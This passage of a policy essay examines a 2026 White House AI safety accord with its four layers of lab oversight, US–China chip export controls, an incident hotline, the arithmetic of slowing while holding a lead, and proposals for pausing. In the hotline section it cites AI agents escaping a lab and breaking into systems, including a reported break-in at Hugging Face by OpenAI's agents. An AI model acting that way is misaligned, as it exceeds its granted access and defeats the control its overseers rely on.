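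Fifteen days later he signed a safety agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers today's frontier models as well as AI beyond human ability, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

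The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text's four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
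3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers training, which many earlier safety promises neglected. The third is weaker than it looks, because an auditor can confirm that a lab's controls work as described without judging whether they are adequate. In his November proposal, Amodei wanted evaluators to judge both. None of the four layers limits the speed of development or gives the auditor power to stop it.

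The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

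American law might still give the promises a little force through two routes, both slow and uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission has punished companies for breaking their published privacy policies, and it could try to do the same when a company breaks a published safety commitment. Shareholders can also sometimes sue directors who ignore warnings, and a board committee that receives safety reports will find it harder to claim it didn't know about them.

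Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when signing up its four assessors in November. But it sets no penalty for a lab that ignores all four layers.

The labs disagree about who should enforce a slowdown. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's in November. It called for shared limits on AI's capability relative to people, which would rise only as developers proved their safeguards, but it named no government role or means of enforcement. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027, which will need Trump's signature unless two thirds of both houses vote to override a veto.

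Foreign governments and the UN added pressure in November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree a global framework within a year, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles on human control before a British AI law. France launched the Paris Call, whose signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise outside testing only "where appropriate". None of these efforts would bind labs without national laws, and the US government has shown little interest. In New Delhi in February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported.

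### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei had described a plan for dealing with a rival that does not slow down before he made his call. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, he imagined that the United States was two years ahead of China and could use six months of that lead to make its own models safe. He saw no good option if the two countries were level, because Americans would have to fear both an unsafe Chinese model and Chinese domination. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and he favoured export controls to hold China back.

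By November he had lowered his estimate of the lead to rarely more than 6 to 12 months, a quarter of which is six weeks to three months.

However, OpenAI and Google can maintain America's lead over China while Anthropic waits until January, provided the three labs are only a few months apart. The objection that a slowdown helps China is therefore weak against Anthropic's six-week delay, but much stronger against a law that slows every American lab. Lifland estimates that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is about 30% to 80% of the lead.

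A simple calculation shows what else the plan needs. Let *L* be the lead in months of progress at America's full speed. Let *u* be the speed American labs choose and *r* the speed of Chinese labs, both as fractions of America's full speed. If *r* is greater than *u*, China catches up after *L*/(*r* − *u*) months. By then the United States has delayed dangerous AI by *L* × (1 − *u*)/(*r* − *u*) months. The table uses leads of 6 and 12 months.

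| American labs | China at full speed | China at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Level in 6 to 12 months; delay of 6 to 12 | Level in 8 to 16 months; delay of 8 to 16 |
| Go at half speed | Level in 12 to 24 months; delay of 6 to 12 | Level in 24 to 48 months; delay of 12 to 24 |

If China keeps going at full speed, the longest America can delay without falling behind is the length of its lead, however it spreads the slowdown. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. On these figures, America could take that time without losing its lead only if its labs halved their speed instead of stopping and something also slowed China by about a quarter. The formula assumes steady speeds, and recursive self-improvement could make them very uneven.

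It also treats China's speed as independent of America's, which is probably wrong. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Labs that do this have less to copy when the leader slows down or delays a release, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. But if the gap was already closing, then *r* was above 1, and even racing at full speed would not have preserved the lead.

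### Holding the line on chips

Export controls are Amodei's main means of slowing China. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to both the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In its policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

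Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten the controls. The Chip Security bill would require exported chips to carry technology that verifies their location. This could also help with a later agreement, because inspectors need to know where a chip is before they can check what it is doing.

The controls are unreliable at present. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December after a month of leaks and scandal over the controls, describes a choice between bargaining them away in a trade relationship with China and enforcing them robustly. Rhodium expects something in between. If so, Amodei would be pacing American labs while relying on controls that may not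 hold China back.

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* sets out the argument that strict controls are self-defeating because they encourage a rival to develop competing technology, which may eventually be better. On this view, America should instead sell its chips so widely that they become the world's standard. Huang has made this argument all year, and Nvidia would profit from the policy. The argument could be right over ten years and still be a poor guide to the next two. Anyone who expects decisive AI systems by 2028 will care far more about how many chips China has now than about whose chips lead in 2036.

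### What Beijing might agree to

The first agreement, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, is modest. The White House announced it during a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei applauded it in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American lab and broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless someone quickly explained what had happened.

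A hotline does not oblige either country to slow down, or even to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A slightly more substantial precedent came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be similar, because each side would give up something it has little reason to want.

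When it comes to slowing the frontier, however, the two halves of Amodei's plan conflict. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Export controls are meant to keep it there. If they stay in force whatever China does, agreeing to slow brings it no relief from them. Salib would use the threat of throttling China's AI as leverage for a deal that restrains both countries. For that to work, Washington must be willing to ease the pressure when Beijing complies, but Amodei has asked it to keep the controls while it negotiates.

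Neither government took up Amodei's call at first. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, summed up the response as "Washington and Beijing pass". But earlier statements suggest that China's government is willing to talk about safety, at least in public, and objects to exclusion. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Relief from that ban would be worth something to Chinese labs in a negotiation.

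### Whether slowing helps China

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the most common objection in its title, and Leavy thinks Trump's instincts on this are right. The concern is reasonable. Better AI already finds flaws in software faster than people can, and a country that could break into its adversary's networks while protecting its own would have a serious military advantage. A government that slowed its own labs and misjudged its lead might not be able to make up the lost time.

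Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, since factories, energy, alliances and trained engineers also decide wars, and how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants for it.

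His best point is that if AI becomes powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, there is no good reason to assume the country that built it will still control it. Amodei fears both that China will lead in AI and that AI may escape human control. The gift-to-China argument therefore works best for AI that is very useful in war but remains under its owners' control. If AI becomes more powerful than that, winning the race may be no better than losing it.

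### Pausing first and negotiating from there

The AI Futures Project expects that making AI safe will require a slowdown of many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough.

By the formula above, to gain five years at half speed, the United States would have to keep Chinese labs to between 55% and 60% of America's full speed for a decade. No one has claimed that export controls can slow Chinese labs that much for that long.

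The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating, partly to show China that it is serious. The group has two possible deals in mind, including the treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. If the talks failed and American labs had to resume, the government would look for other ways to slow China down.

A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because the United States has to give something up. It also answers a suspicion that Chinese negotiators could easily hold, that Americans want only others to slow down. But the American lead would shrink during negotiations, and if China kept going at its present speed, it would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The New START nuclear treaty took the United States and Russia about a year to negotiate in 2009 and 2010, even though they had decades of practice and knew how to count missiles.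 The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years.

On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warned against unilateral American delays. A week earlier he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. If he would now accept a pause on those terms, most of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about whether a freeze is possible and who should move first.

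Both plans require negotiations with Beijing, and neither Amodei nor the AI Futures Project controls whether those happen. Amodei would have American labs continue until a deal exists, so a government that never seriously tries for one can let them continue indefinitely. The AI Futures Project would pause first, but China could then prolong the talks while its labs catch up. A government that paused first would need to decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to give up and how it would measure what was left. It could make a rough estimate from public Chinese models, but this would miss anything Chinese labs had built and not released.
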